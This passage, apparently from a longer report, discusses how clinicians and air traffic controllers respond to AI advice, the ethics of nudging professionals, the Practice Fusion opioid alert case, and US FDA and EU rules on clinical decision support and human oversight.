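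Better reasoning by the model would not have solved this problem. A system that gave reasons for its score would have cited the wrong family history, and one that estimated its own confidence could have given a wrong answer a high rating. The workers did better because they could check the facts independently of the system. A designer who hides the underlying records to keep the screen simple, or who lets the system make low-risk decisions alone, removes that protection.

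Overrides are not always this informative. Most of the bail judges described earlier did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 1,905 women in the AI group whose examinations the AI had tagged as normal, and 20 of them, about one in 95, had cancer. Among all the women recalled in that group, about one in seven had cancer. Most recalls that overrode the tag were false alarms, though they were very valuable for the 20 women with cancer.

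When someone overrides the system, the organisation can record what the system showed, what the person decided and which facts she relied on, then look for patterns. If overrides suddenly become more common for families with a long case history, somebody should check how the software processes those histories. This works only if staff feel safe giving honest reasons. The organisation shouldn't count overrides as failures to comply or retrain the system to copy every one.

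## Fitting advice to a clinician's decision style

One physician may override most of a system's advice while a colleague with similar patients accepts nearly all of it. A designer could show both physicians the same screen or give each the kind of advice they are most likely to use. Tailoring the advice requires a way to measure how clinicians differ and evidence that those differences should affect the design.

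### Measuring decision style

Researchers usually measure decision style with questionnaires. The General Decision-Making Style inventory, which Scott and Bruce published in 1995, has 25 statements about how people make important decisions. The answers give five scores: rational (gathering and weighing information), intuitive (relying on hunches), dependent (seeking advice), avoidant (putting decisions off) and spontaneous (deciding on the spot). One person can score highly on several. The statements behind the dependent score are about help from other people, so it may not predict who will rely on software.

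The Physicians' Reactions to Uncertainty scales, which Gerrity and colleagues developed in the 1990s, are specific to medicine. They measure how anxious uncertainty makes a doctor, how much she worries about bad outcomes, and how reluctant she is to admit uncertainty to patients or mistakes to colleagues.

Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, is measured with a questionnaire whose widely used form has 18 statements. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, shortened it to four statements and split people into "low" and "high" groups at the median score. This is quick, but the split can put two people with nearly identical scores in different groups.

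These questionnaires don't measure expertise, meaning how good someone's decisions are, or habits of practice, such as treating early or waiting. Suppose a physician usually waits before giving a septic patient a vasopressor. She may dislike committing while unsure, which is part of her style. She may have learned to recognise patients who recover without the drug, which is expertise. Or she may have trained in a hospital where everyone gave fluid first, which is habit. Her past orders would look much the same in all three cases, but only the first is a reason to fit the advice to her style. If she is an expert, the system should perhaps leave more cases to her, and if she is following a habit, it may need to challenge her.

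### Four responses to sepsis advice

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known description of how clinicians differ in their use of AI advice. In the study, 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while treating four patients with sepsis, three of them with advice from a model called the AI Clinician. The researchers chose cases where the model disagreed with what most clinicians had done for similar patients.

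Seven clinicians ignored the advice in all three cases. Twelve negotiated with it, accepting some parts and rejecting, changing or delaying others. For example, one clinician decided to follow a recommendation to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and added some. Three considered the advice as a whole and either followed it completely or decided for themselves. The remaining two trusted it, accepting at least part of every recommendation.

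Three decisions each are too few to show that the clinicians fall into these four types. The advice influenced 27 of the 72 decisions (37.5%). If all 24 clinicians had a 37.5% chance of being influenced each time, about six would still have ignored the advice all three times by chance (0.625³ × 24 ≈ 5.9). The study found seven. Some clinicians probably are less open to advice than others, but this study can't distinguish them from clinicians who happened to get three cases they felt sure about.

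The groups did not seem to reflect seniority. Both clinicians who trusted the advice were attending physicians, the most senior grade, but so were five of the seven who ignored it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* suggests that attitudes to rules and statistics in medicine may matter more than experience, but the researchers did not measure these attitudes.

Later work by the same group kept the idea of negotiation, in the form of the advice adaptation described earlier, but did not sort clinicians into types. The 2026 sepsis experiment classified decisions instead of physicians. While following hospital rounds for *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, the researchers saw that habits of practice differed greatly even among intensive care units in one hospital system, and concluded that clinicians therefore needed different kinds of help. This is a reason to adapt advice to a unit's habits and problems,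 which a questionnaire about personal style would not reveal.

### Advice that matches the user's own solution

The most direct tests of personalised advice have involved air traffic controllers, whose job includes resolving conflicts between aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) tested whether controllers accept advice more readily when it matches their own way of solving a conflict. The paper calls this match "strategic conformance", a term unrelated to conformal prediction.

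Sixteen controllers first resolved simulated conflicts without help. Each conflict came up four times, disguised so that controllers would not recognise it. Two weeks later, they faced the same conflicts again with what they believed was automated advice. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own earlier solution, and the rest replayed a colleague's different but workable one.

*Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) reports that air traffic controllers accepted 75.0% of the advice based on their own solutions and 56.6% of the advice based on a colleague's. They responded about a second faster to advice based on their own solutions. All the advice would have kept the aircraft apart, so the experiment shows that people prefer familiar solutions, but not that those solutions are better. Controllers accepted both kinds of advice more often when traffic was heavy, perhaps because they had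 less time to examine it.

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions, possibly because people don't always solve the same problem in the same way. Westin, Borst and Hilburn's *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* describes a study of this with 14 Swedish controllers and trainees, and defines a consistent solution in four ways. A controller might always turn the same aircraft, for example, or always send the aircraft she turns behind the other one. Ten of the 14 were fully consistent by at least one definition. Across his experiments, Westin found that controllers were consistent in their broad strategy but not in details such as the exact angle of a turn. Software that copies someone's past decisions may therefore copy details that person never cared about.

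The Swedish study gave only weak support for matching. Nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 pieces of matching advice and 12 of 18 pieces of other advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 pieces of advice of either kind. Some participants said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so even a high acceptance rate may not mean users agree with the advice.

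In a larger study, *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues compared personal advice with two realistic alternatives. They gave 34 air traffic controllers in Italy and Sweden personal advice that followed the controller's own pattern, group advice that followed the typical pattern of the controllers in the study, and optimised advice that ignored both patterns and tried to keep aircraft safely apart with little deviation from their routes.

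In one Italian scenario, air traffic controllers agreed more with the optimised advice than with the personal advice. In one Swedish scenario they preferred the personal advice, and in the other they rated both about equally. The optimised advice aimed to keep aircraft about seven nautical miles apart in Italy but ten and a half in Sweden. Controllers generally responded better to it when its target was close to the gap they usually left. A system might therefore need to match only this preference, and the researchers suggest letting controllers adjust the gap within an otherwise optimised system.

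Even this study did not have enough data to train a separate model for each controller. Each controller had solved each conflict only six times, so the researchers based the personal advice on patterns they found in those solutions. Training personal models can work for simpler tasks. *Building Strategic Conformal Automation for Air Traffic Control Using Machine Learning* describes automation based on an operator's own decisions. In an experiment with twelve novices that Westin and colleagues summarise, personal models predicted people's solutions better than a model trained on everyone, and they worked best for people who were consistent.

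### Learning which support suits which person

Software can also keep the same underlying advice and learn which form of support to give. Bhatt and Chen (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a tool called Modiste that starts with no information about the user. For each case, it chooses a form of support, such as a prediction from an LLM or the consensus of experts, and uses the result to improve its next choice. This method, called a contextual bandit, must balance using the support that has worked best so far for similar cases with trying other forms that might work better.

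Bhatt and Chen used simulations to identify the patterns of expertise for which a personal policy does better than one policy for everybody. A radiologist who reads chest X-rays well but struggles with fractures might benefit from help with fractures only. Such a policy adapts to expertise rather than decision style, and it requires no questionnaire.

Learning which form of support suits a clinician requires a lot of feedback. Suppose a clinician is right 75% of the time with one form and 85% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with a standard significance test, a hospital would need about 250 of her decisions with each form. A bandit algorithm can start using the better form more often much sooner, but it may also settle on the worse one after a run of bad luck. The hospital must also know which decisions were right, which is feasible for fractures but much harder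 for sepsis treatment. Her skills may change before she reaches 500 cases.

Buçinca and colleagues needed less data from each person because they learned one policy for people with a low need for cognition and another for people with a high one. Members of the public chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, based on details such as age, goals and medical conditions. The system could show nothing, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button to request both.

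The policy based its choice on five inputs. These were the person's need for cognition, the topic of the question (such as safety or intensity), whether the AI's answer was right, how well the person had done on that topic so far, and how well they had done at the start. The topic had four possible values and each of the others had two, which makes 64 possible situations. The researchers scored each form of support with:

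**reward = (1 − λ) · correct now + λ · correct later without help**

"Correct now" and "correct later" are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The system optimizes only for accuracy on the current question when λ is 0, and only for learning when λ is 1. Values in between trade off the two.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards which actions work best. Their version kept a table with an estimated value for each form of support in each situation, and updated it from recorded decisions. When the goal was accuracy, each update was:

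**new estimate = old estimate + α · (reward − old estimate)**

Here α sets the size of each update. If the estimate for showing an explanation is 0.60, α is 0.1 and the person answers correctly, the estimate rises to 0.64. After many passes through the data, the policy picks the support with the highest estimate. When the goal was learning, the update also included rewards expected from later questions.

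The data came from 142 people who each answered 24 questions in the part of the study where they could receive support. That gave 3,408 decisions across 256 combinations of situation and support, or about 13 per combination. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so combinations in which it was wrong had only about seven decisions each. The researchers collected the data before using the policies, which avoids experimenting on people while a policy is still poor. A hospital could do the same with past records only if its clinicians had already received several kinds of support in similar cases.

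In a first experiment with 316 people, both groups were more accurate under the accuracy policies than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. With these policies, people with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time, compared with 59% on their own and 71.4% for the AI. A second experiment with 964 people confirmed the advantage for both groups.

Most of this success probably had little to do with personality. The policies tended to show a recommendation when the AI was right and nothing when it was wrong. They could do this because the researchers had supplied data on which answers were right. A real system would have to estimate this. The accuracy policies for the two groups did not differ significantly.

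Need for cognition mattered more for learning. The learning policy for people with a low need for cognition gave explanations without recommendations, and support on request, more often than the policy for people with a high need. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition learned more with their learning policy than with their accuracy policy, but no more than people who always saw a recommendation and an explanation. The second experiment did not replicate the advantage over the accuracy policy. Neither experiment gave people the policy made for the other group, which would have been the most direct test of whether fitting support to personality helps.

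### Changing the format or the treatment

A system can adapt its format to each clinician while making the same facts and the same ranking of treatments available to all of them. One physician might see the recommendation first and another the evidence, or one might get a table and another a short paragraph. A system that adapts its content recommends different treatments for the same patient depending on who is reading. Format can also affect which facts a physician receives, because one who never opens the second page won't see the facts on it.

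The main argument for adapting content is that advice can't help if clinicians don't use it. The Kenyan clinicians who seldom followed red alerts in full might have done so more often if the advice had been closer to their usual practice. Westin, Borst and Hilburn propose matching advice closely to users' style when a system is new, then gradually reducing the match as they come to trust it. The software could then introduce better solutions that users would have rejected at first. None of the studies described here tested this, and Westin warns that matching can increase trust regardless of how well the system performs.

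The case against fitting advice to a person's decision style is stronger in medicine, because advice that only repeats the clinician's own decision can't correct it. The clinician in the first worked example disagrees with the system about 380 of her 1,000 patients and makes 102 more correct decisions with its help. Suppose the designer changes the system to give her own answer in half of those disagreements. She trusts it more, and in the remaining disagreements she accepts 80% of its correct advice instead of 60%, and 40% of its wrong advice instead of 30%. She now corrects 96 mistakes and makes 28 new ones, a net gain of 68 correct decisions instead of 102. But her final decisions match the advice 93% of the time, up from 81%, so a hospital that measured agreement would conclude that the system had improved.

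Matching can also turn differences between doctors into differences in care. The system might recommend more fluid for a patient with septic shock on Monday and a vasopressor on Tuesday because a different physician is on duty. The next physician also has to take over a plan that the software fitted to the previous one. Westin and colleagues raise the same concern about air traffic control, where a controller who takes over needs to understand what the previous controller was doing.

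Some variation in the advice given to different physicians is harmless. If two anti-inflammatory drugs suit a patient equally well, the system may as well suggest the one the physician knows best. This resembles letting air traffic controllers choose how far apart to keep aircraft, within safe limits. But trade-offs between comfort and survival are the patient's to make, and advice about them shouldn't depend on whether the physician dislikes uncertainty.

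Adapting the format avoids most of these problems, and some useful changes require no information about the clinician. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* suggests helping clinicians judge the parts of a recommendation separately. A sepsis system could compare giving fluid first with starting fluid and a vasopressor at the same time, since many physicians already think about the choice this way. Physicians could still follow the whole recommendation if they wanted to.

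### What clinicians prefer and what helps them

The simplest way to fit a format to clinicians is to let them choose it, but people don't always choose what improves their decisions. In the 2023 sepsis study, clinicians rated the AI about 0.8 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it showed which measurements had influenced its recommendation, and they said it raised their confidence more. Yet their treatment choices matched the AI's recommendation exactly about 42% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 33% when they had no AI. The researchers could not tell which decisions were right, so the explanation may have improved clinicians' reasoning or only made the AI more persuasive.

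Several clinicians judged the AI by how closely it agreed with them. One said that advice "not very in line with what I would personally do" was not useful. Another suggested testing the system by how often it matched their own past decisions, but this test would also reward the system for repeating their mistakes.

Ratings can also depend on where people think the advice comes from. In the Swedish air traffic study, experienced controllers rated solutions as safer and closer to their own when the researchers said a human controller had produced them than when the same solutions were labelled as automated. The differences were small and came from only a handful of people.

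In the earlier meal experiment, the least popular designs reduced over-reliance most, but what people like and what helps them don't always conflict. In the first experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people with a low need for cognition who enjoyed the task more also tended to learn more. Trust was a worse sign of benefit than enjoyment, because people who trusted the AI more also tended to accept more of its wrong suggestions.

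The same researchers also found that people with a low need for cognition seldom asked for the AI's help when they had to click for it. If a hospital puts advice behind a button to respect clinicians' preferences, those who could benefit from it may never see it. The hospital should first test how well clinicians decide with each format, using cases with known answers. If two formats lead to equally good decisions, clinicians can use whichever they like.

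## Whether professionals may be nudged, and what the law asks

A hospital that decides how to present advice to its clinicians also decides how strongly to steer them, and it can do this without asking them. Much of the debate about nudges concerns people who choose for themselves, such as diners or savers. A clinician chooses on behalf of a patient, which weakens some objections to nudging and strengthens others.

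### The case for nudging clinicians

*How Should Clinicians’ Performance Be Assessed* (Richardson, 2020) discusses a fictional case. Dr R, a trainee in intensive care, puts a 60-year-old woman with lung disease on a ventilator. He accepts the pressure settings that the hospital's software fills in because he doesn't know that he needs to change them. The settings are too high for her and probably injure her lungs, and she dies eight hours after admission.

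Richardson, a physician, defends defaults anyway. Every ordering system presents choices in some way, so she thinks hospitals should design the presentation deliberately, to give as many patients as possible the best care. The settings that killed one patient may have saved others from typing errors. But the fact that software must have some layout doesn't show that the hospital may choose one in order to change what doctors do. The designer could have left the ventilator settings blank, and Dr R would then have had to think or ask for help.

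A better argument is that a clinician's discretion exists for the patient's sake. A saver who turns down a good pension mainly harms herself, and many people think she is entitled to do so, but a physician has no similar right to choose badly for a patient. Physicians are free to prescribe because patients differ and they can see how, so a nudge towards better treatment doesn't take away anything they were entitled to. Hospitals already restrict them more than a nudge does by limiting which drugs they can order.

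A nudge leaves a doctor free to refuse. If a hospital banned high ventilator pressures, the ban would stop even a doctor whose patient needed them. If the hospital made a lower pressure the default instead, that doctor could change it, provided she noticed it and knew enough to disagree.

Richardson also argues that nudges work where gentler methods achieve little. She reports that education, feedback and financial incentives generally reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing by 10%. In one large trial, the rate fell from 19.9% to 3.7% among doctors who were told how they compared with their colleagues. These figures overstate the nudge's effect. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), who describe the trial in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, also found a fall from 24.1% to 13.1% among doctors who received no nudge.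 The comparison with colleagues accounted for only about five percentage points of the fall.

### Hidden influence and lost skill

Clinicians often don't notice how a nudge affects them. Richardson likens nudges to optical illusions and calls them "hidden-in-plain-sight interventions". A doctor who doesn't realise that somebody chose a pre-filled number to influence her can't dispute it as she could a hospital guideline.

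The usual reply is that the hospital should disclose the nudge, which need not destroy its effect. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) told people about a default in a hypothetical form on end-of-life care, either before or after they filled it in, and let them revise their answers. The default still influenced them. This counters the claim that defaults work only by deceiving people, but it also means a warning may not protect anyone from a bad default. The participants were not clinicians, who might respond differently.

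Disclosure is more useful if it gives the clinician something to check. A line stating which patients the ventilator settings were meant for might have helped Dr R, while a note that "this form uses defaults" would not have. Richardson recommends brief instructions of the first kind.

Defaults may also erode the skill clinicians need to override them. A trainee who never chooses ventilator settings may never learn how, and will then accept good and bad defaults alike. Evidence of such a loss comes from a different kind of AI assistance. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI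 and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

Hospitals could reply that nobody needs to keep every skill, and that a doctor who spends less time on routine settings can spend more on unusual patients. That is reasonable for a platelet count but much less reassuring for ventilator settings, where the same doctor has to recognise the patient whom the default doesn't fit. Trainees could enter their own settings first and then see the default, though this would take some extra time.

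### Who chooses the target and who takes the blame

The argument from the patient's interest supports a nudge only if the nudge serves that interest. Whoever controls the form may also want to save money, shorten hospital stays or sell a drug. These aims sometimes coincide with good care, as with generic drugs, so a clinician can't tell whose interest a nudge serves from which option it favors. If the hospital published the evidence for each default, she could at least find out.

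Richardson argues against holding Dr R fully responsible, though she notes that supporters of nudges could do so because he was free to change the settings. Her reason is that defaults affect behaviour strongly, often without people's awareness, and trainees are probably the most susceptible. She would compare a doctor with others at the same level who used the same software. If most of them would have made the mistake, she thinks Dr R should not face discipline, and his supervisors and the hospital should share responsibility.

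This seems fair to Dr R, but if the default misled everyone, the comparison would excuse them all, so someone must also be responsible for the default itself. Richardson wants hospitals to try such tools on a small scale before using them widely, ideally starting where mistakes do little harm, and to measure the tools' effect on patients.

### Steering that reaches the patient

A nudge can affect a patient who never sees the screen. In *Computer knows best?*, McDougall (2019) raises this objection to systems that rank treatments, such as IBM's Watson for Oncology, which did so for individual cancer patients. A ranking depends on a standard, such as length of survival, but a patient may care more about staying well enough to work or avoiding a particular side effect. McDougall argues that if the standard is fixed and hidden, medicine could return to the paternalism of "doctor knows best",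 with a computer in the doctor's place.

Suppose one treatment gives a patient 24 months to live and another gives 20 months with milder side effects. A system that ranks by survival puts the 24-month treatment first. But the patient may consider a month on that treatment worth 0.7 of a month in good health, and a month on the milder one worth 0.9. The treatments are then worth 16.8 and 18 healthy months to her, and the order reverses. The system's survival figures are already correct, so more survival data would not fix the ranking. The ranking is wrong for her because it doesn't weigh side effects as she does.

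Di Nucci (2019), in *Should we be afraid of medical AI?*, replies that McDougall fails to distinguish evidence-based advice from decision-making. Doctor and patient can treat a ranking as information and still choose according to the patient's values. That is true in principle, but the first item on a list may influence which treatments the doctor mentions and how she describes them, and a patient who doesn't know about the ranking can't correct for it.

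As a remedy, McDougall proposes "value-flexible" software, which would take account of the patient's goals when it ranks treatments. This could improve on ordinary care if it prompted a conversation that would not otherwise happen, but it depends on patients knowing what they want. *Nudges and hard choices* argues that people facing major medical decisions sometimes have no settled preference between comfort and longer life, and form one by choosing. A nudge can take away the opportunity to form a preference this way, even when it leads to an option the patient would later accept. A patient in septic shock may be unable to state any preference, so the physician has to rely on relatives or the patient's earlier wishes.

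A doctor's own words can also steer the patient. *Critical Care Physicians’ Perspectives on Nudging in Communication* reports on 54 physicians at three Boston hospitals, who saw nudging as a natural part of talking to patients, though most had ethical concerns about it. A physician who frames a choice herself can at least notice that she is doing so, but if software has already influenced her view, she may pass that influence on while believing she is giving only her own opinion.

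### Nudges that adapt to each person

Yeung (2017) argues in *'Hypernudge'* that data-driven nudges are more powerful than fixed ones. Software can observe how someone responds, change what she sees next, and combine her data with many other people's to improve the steering. When a cafeteria puts fruit by the till, everyone sees the same fruit and anyone who objects can point to it, whereas an adaptive screen may look different to each user and change from week to week.

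A hospital could therefore approve the design of an advisory system without knowing what the system will show its clinicians. Software that learned which doctors give in after a second alert could repeat alerts only to them. Patients might benefit if the alerts were right, but the software would have picked those doctors because they give in, not because they were mistaken. Yeung doubts that notice and consent, the usual protections for personal data, can deal with this kind of influence.

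One response is to let the software adapt only within limits the hospital has approved, and to record what each clinician saw. Someone could then compare the screens of two doctors with similar patients. Following the earlier distinction, a sensible limit would let the software adapt the format but not the treatment.

These replies suggest when a hospital may reasonably nudge its clinicians. Clinicians should be able to find out that a nudge exists, who chose it and why, and to refuse it quickly without fear of punishment. Good evidence should show that the nudge's target benefits patients, and the software should leave trade-offs between a patient's own goals to the patient. The hospital should test the nudge and keep checking its effects. None of these conditions is enough alone, as a criminal case in the United States showed.

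### The Practice Fusion case

Practice Fusion gave doctors' offices free medical-record software and earned money partly by letting drug companies sponsor alerts. In July 2016 it launched an alert about pain, and the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true, calls the sponsor "Pharma Co. X". Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, later admitted paying Practice Fusion to recommend its extended-release opioids, according to the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. These drugs act longer than immediate-release opioids and carry a greater risk of overdose.

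The companies had first discussed software to screen patients for the risk of opioid abuse, but they dropped that idea and developed an alert to increase sales. Practice Fusion estimated that the alert would bring Purdue 2,777 patients and $8.5 million to $11.3 million in opioid revenue, for a fee of just under $1 million. Purdue's marketing staff proposed changes to the design, including a box for doctors to tick when they started a patient on an extended-release opioid.

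The alert prompted doctors to record a pain score. If a patient scored at least four out of ten more than once within a few months, or had chronic pain, further alerts prompted the doctor to ask about the pain in detail and choose a follow-up plan from a menu. The menu had nine entries, including physical therapy, non-opioid painkillers, surgery and referral to a specialist. Another was "opioid therapy", followed by short-acting and extended-release drugs in brackets.

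Four months before the launch, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had published a guideline on opioids for chronic pain. The CDC recommended other treatments over opioids and advised doctors who did prescribe opioids to start with immediate-release ones. Staff at both companies read the guideline while developing the alert but did not include its recommendations.

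The alert met one of the conditions very well. Doctors could easily refuse opioids, since the menu preselected nothing and listed opioids "on equal footing" with everything else. But the equal footing was misleading, because the guideline did not treat the options as equal. A doctor who took the menu for a neutral summary of good practice had no reason to distrust it.

The alert failed the disclosure condition. Practice Fusion planned it as an "unbranded" message, and nothing in the menu showed that a drug company's marketing department had paid for it. Naming the sponsor would have helped, but a doctor would still have needed to know the CDC guideline to notice what was missing from the menu.

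The worst failure was in what the alert steered users toward. The contract said the project would follow national evidence-based guidelines, so a written promise would not have protected a hospital that bought such software. To catch the problem, someone without a financial interest would have had to compare the alert with the guidelines.

The alert appeared about 230 million times before it ended in spring 2019. Doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not, but this difference doesn't show how many prescriptions the alert caused. The alert appeared for patients in pain, so the doctors who saw it probably treated more of these patients.

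In 2020 Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million to Resolve Criminal and Civil Investigations*. Just over $26 million of this was a criminal fine and forfeited proceeds. The rest settled civil claims, some of them about thirteen other sponsored alerts. No court ruled on these civil allegations. The company also had to hire an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before use.

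Independent approval works well against a corrupt target, but only if the reviewer has access to the evidence it needs. Prosecutors later alleged that Practice Fusion had denied its reviewer adequate access to information and witnesses, and had failed to hire a replacement when the reviewer resigned. The Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion, Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations* reports that the company denied the allegations and settled in 2022 for a $200,000 fine and an eleven-week extension of the agreement.

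The crime was taking money to recommend drugs that federal health programmes help pay for. A hospital that wrote the same menu without such a payment would probably not have broken the kickback law, even if its patients suffered the same harm. Other rules must therefore address badly designed advice, and the main American ones concern whether software is a medical device.

### When decision support is a medical device

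The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support from the definition of a device, which frees developers from requirements such as clearance before sale. The software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works from medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
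3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any of these criteria is a device. Hospitals can still use it, but the FDA can require evidence that it is safe and effective.

The third criterion seems to allow almost any recommendation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) read it much more narrowly. A list of treatments, prioritized or not, met the criterion, but a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive" did not. *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that the FDA had dropped the approach in its 2019 draft, which depended on whether software "drives" or merely "informs" care.

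The FDA justified its preference for lists by pointing to automation bias. It reasoned that someone who sees a single answer is more likely to accept it without considering other information. This is plausible, but in the sepsis trial described earlier, physicians who saw one recommendation did no worse than those who saw a list.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) replaced this guidance in January 2026.

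| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One recommendation | Fails criterion 3 | Still fails, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria |
| Risk score for a disease | Fails criterion 3 | The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for some scores |
| Time-critical decision | Fails criterion 3 | Fails criterion 4, and in several examples criterion 3 as well |
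| Automation bias | Mainly a reason to prefer lists | A reason to require independent review |

In the FDA's text, software with a single recommendation is still a device, and the agency merely chooses not to enforce the rules. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, another law firm's summary, overstates the change when it says that such software "can be considered non-device". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, point out that the FDA can later reverse its choice not to enforce the rules. They also criticise the agency for making such large changes without asking for public comment.

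The guidance gives examples of software with only one appropriate option to recommend, but no test for identifying such cases. In one example, the software recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics, although doctors could often reasonably choose among several drugs in that situation. In another, it recommends a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", a threshold the guidance does not define. Identifying such cases is even harder for a chatbot, because the number of good answers may change from one question to the next.

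The leniency covers software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts, but not software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the 24-hour version fails the fourth criterion. When a decision is urgent, a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice, and the FDA expects automation bias to be worse.

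An alarm that detects sepsis from a patient's records is a device for this reason. The twelve-plan sepsis system would probably be one too, whether it showed one plan or all twelve, because the physician has to act quickly. This seems right, since the patient has the most to lose when nobody has time to check the advice. Whether a system shows one option or several therefore matters to the FDA mainly in less urgent care.

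### Independent review on paper and in practice

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating what the software is for, which information it uses, how they built it and how well it performed in studies. The software should also flag missing patient data. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA added that developers should put the most relevant information first, to avoid overloading the clinician.

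In one example, software gives psychiatrists or other clinicians a prioritised list of authorised treatments for depression, based on clinical studies. The decision isn't urgent, and the software identifies which facts about the patient it used. It is still a device because it doesn't supply the full studies or show which of them best match the patient.

The criterion requires only that clinicians be able to review the advice. Clinicians in the antibiotic experiment rarely opened the explanations, so software could meet the criterion even if almost nobody reads its documentation. The guidance mentions that some developers may need to test usability. A useful test would measure whether clinicians detect wrong advice, rather than whether they can find the right page.

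Cooley complains that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article, published by an aeronautics institute. One article is weak support, but the experiments described earlier show that the concern is justified. They give much less support to the more specific claim that lists protect clinicians.

The Practice Fusion alert shows another weakness in relying on lists. It offered nine options for a decision that was usually not urgent, so its format fitted the 2022 guidance well. It would probably have failed the independent review requirement, because doctors couldn't see how the companies had selected the options. But a developer could have added references for each treatment and still listed opioids too prominently.

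The guidance also doesn't discuss pre-selected orders, although a ticked box can influence doctors more than a sentence of advice. It accepts order sets "tailored for a particular condition, disease, or clinician preference", as long as the clinician chooses from them and the software meets the other criteria. Hospitals can largely decide for themselves whether to tick one of the orders in advance.

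### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Many medical devices that use AI count as high-risk, as do systems that triage emergency patients and some systems used in courts.

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any situation. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the article calls automation bias, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions. These requirements apply regardless of how urgent the decision is or how many options the system shows.

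A default that takes three screens to undo would be hard to reconcile with the right to disregard the output. Being aware of automation bias is weak protection against it, because clinicians can't always tell when advice has influenced them. A developer who takes the article seriously would need to test whether people catch errors when using the finished design.

These duties do not apply yet. High-risk systems in areas such as emergency triage and the courts were due to comply from 2 August 2026, and those in regulated products such as medical devices a year later. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

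### How jurors judge an override

A clinician may worry about how a court will view her decision to override an AI, even if the law guarantees her right to do so. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, argued that American law gives doctors a reason to follow standard care whatever the AI recommends. A doctor who gives an unusual treatment on an AI's advice and harms the patient could be liable, so the legally safest way for her to use AI is to confirm what she would have done anyway.

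In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how ordinary people would judge such a doctor. They gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four versions of a case in which a patient came to harm. The AI recommended either standard or non-standard treatment, and the physician either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants judged whether the physician's decision was reasonable.

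Participants judged the physician more favourably for accepting the AI's advice than for rejecting it when the AI had recommended standard care. Rejecting a recommendation of non-standard care and giving standard care instead did not protect the physician in the same way. Doctors who expect jurors to react like this have a legal reason to accept advice to give standard care, and less reason than Price and colleagues supposed to reject advice to depart from it.

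In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 people to judge a radiologist whose patient was suing over a missed brain bleed or cancer. In some versions an AI had missed it too, and in others the AI had found it. The table shows the share of participants who sided with the patient.

| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Cancer |
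|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| Also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| Found it, and participants learned that half of its positive findings are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Overriding a correct AI finding made the radiologist look considerably worse, but agreeing with a mistaken AI gave her little protection compared with having no AI. Information about false alarms removed the extra blame in the brain bleed case. In the cancer case, its effect was small and could have been due to chance.

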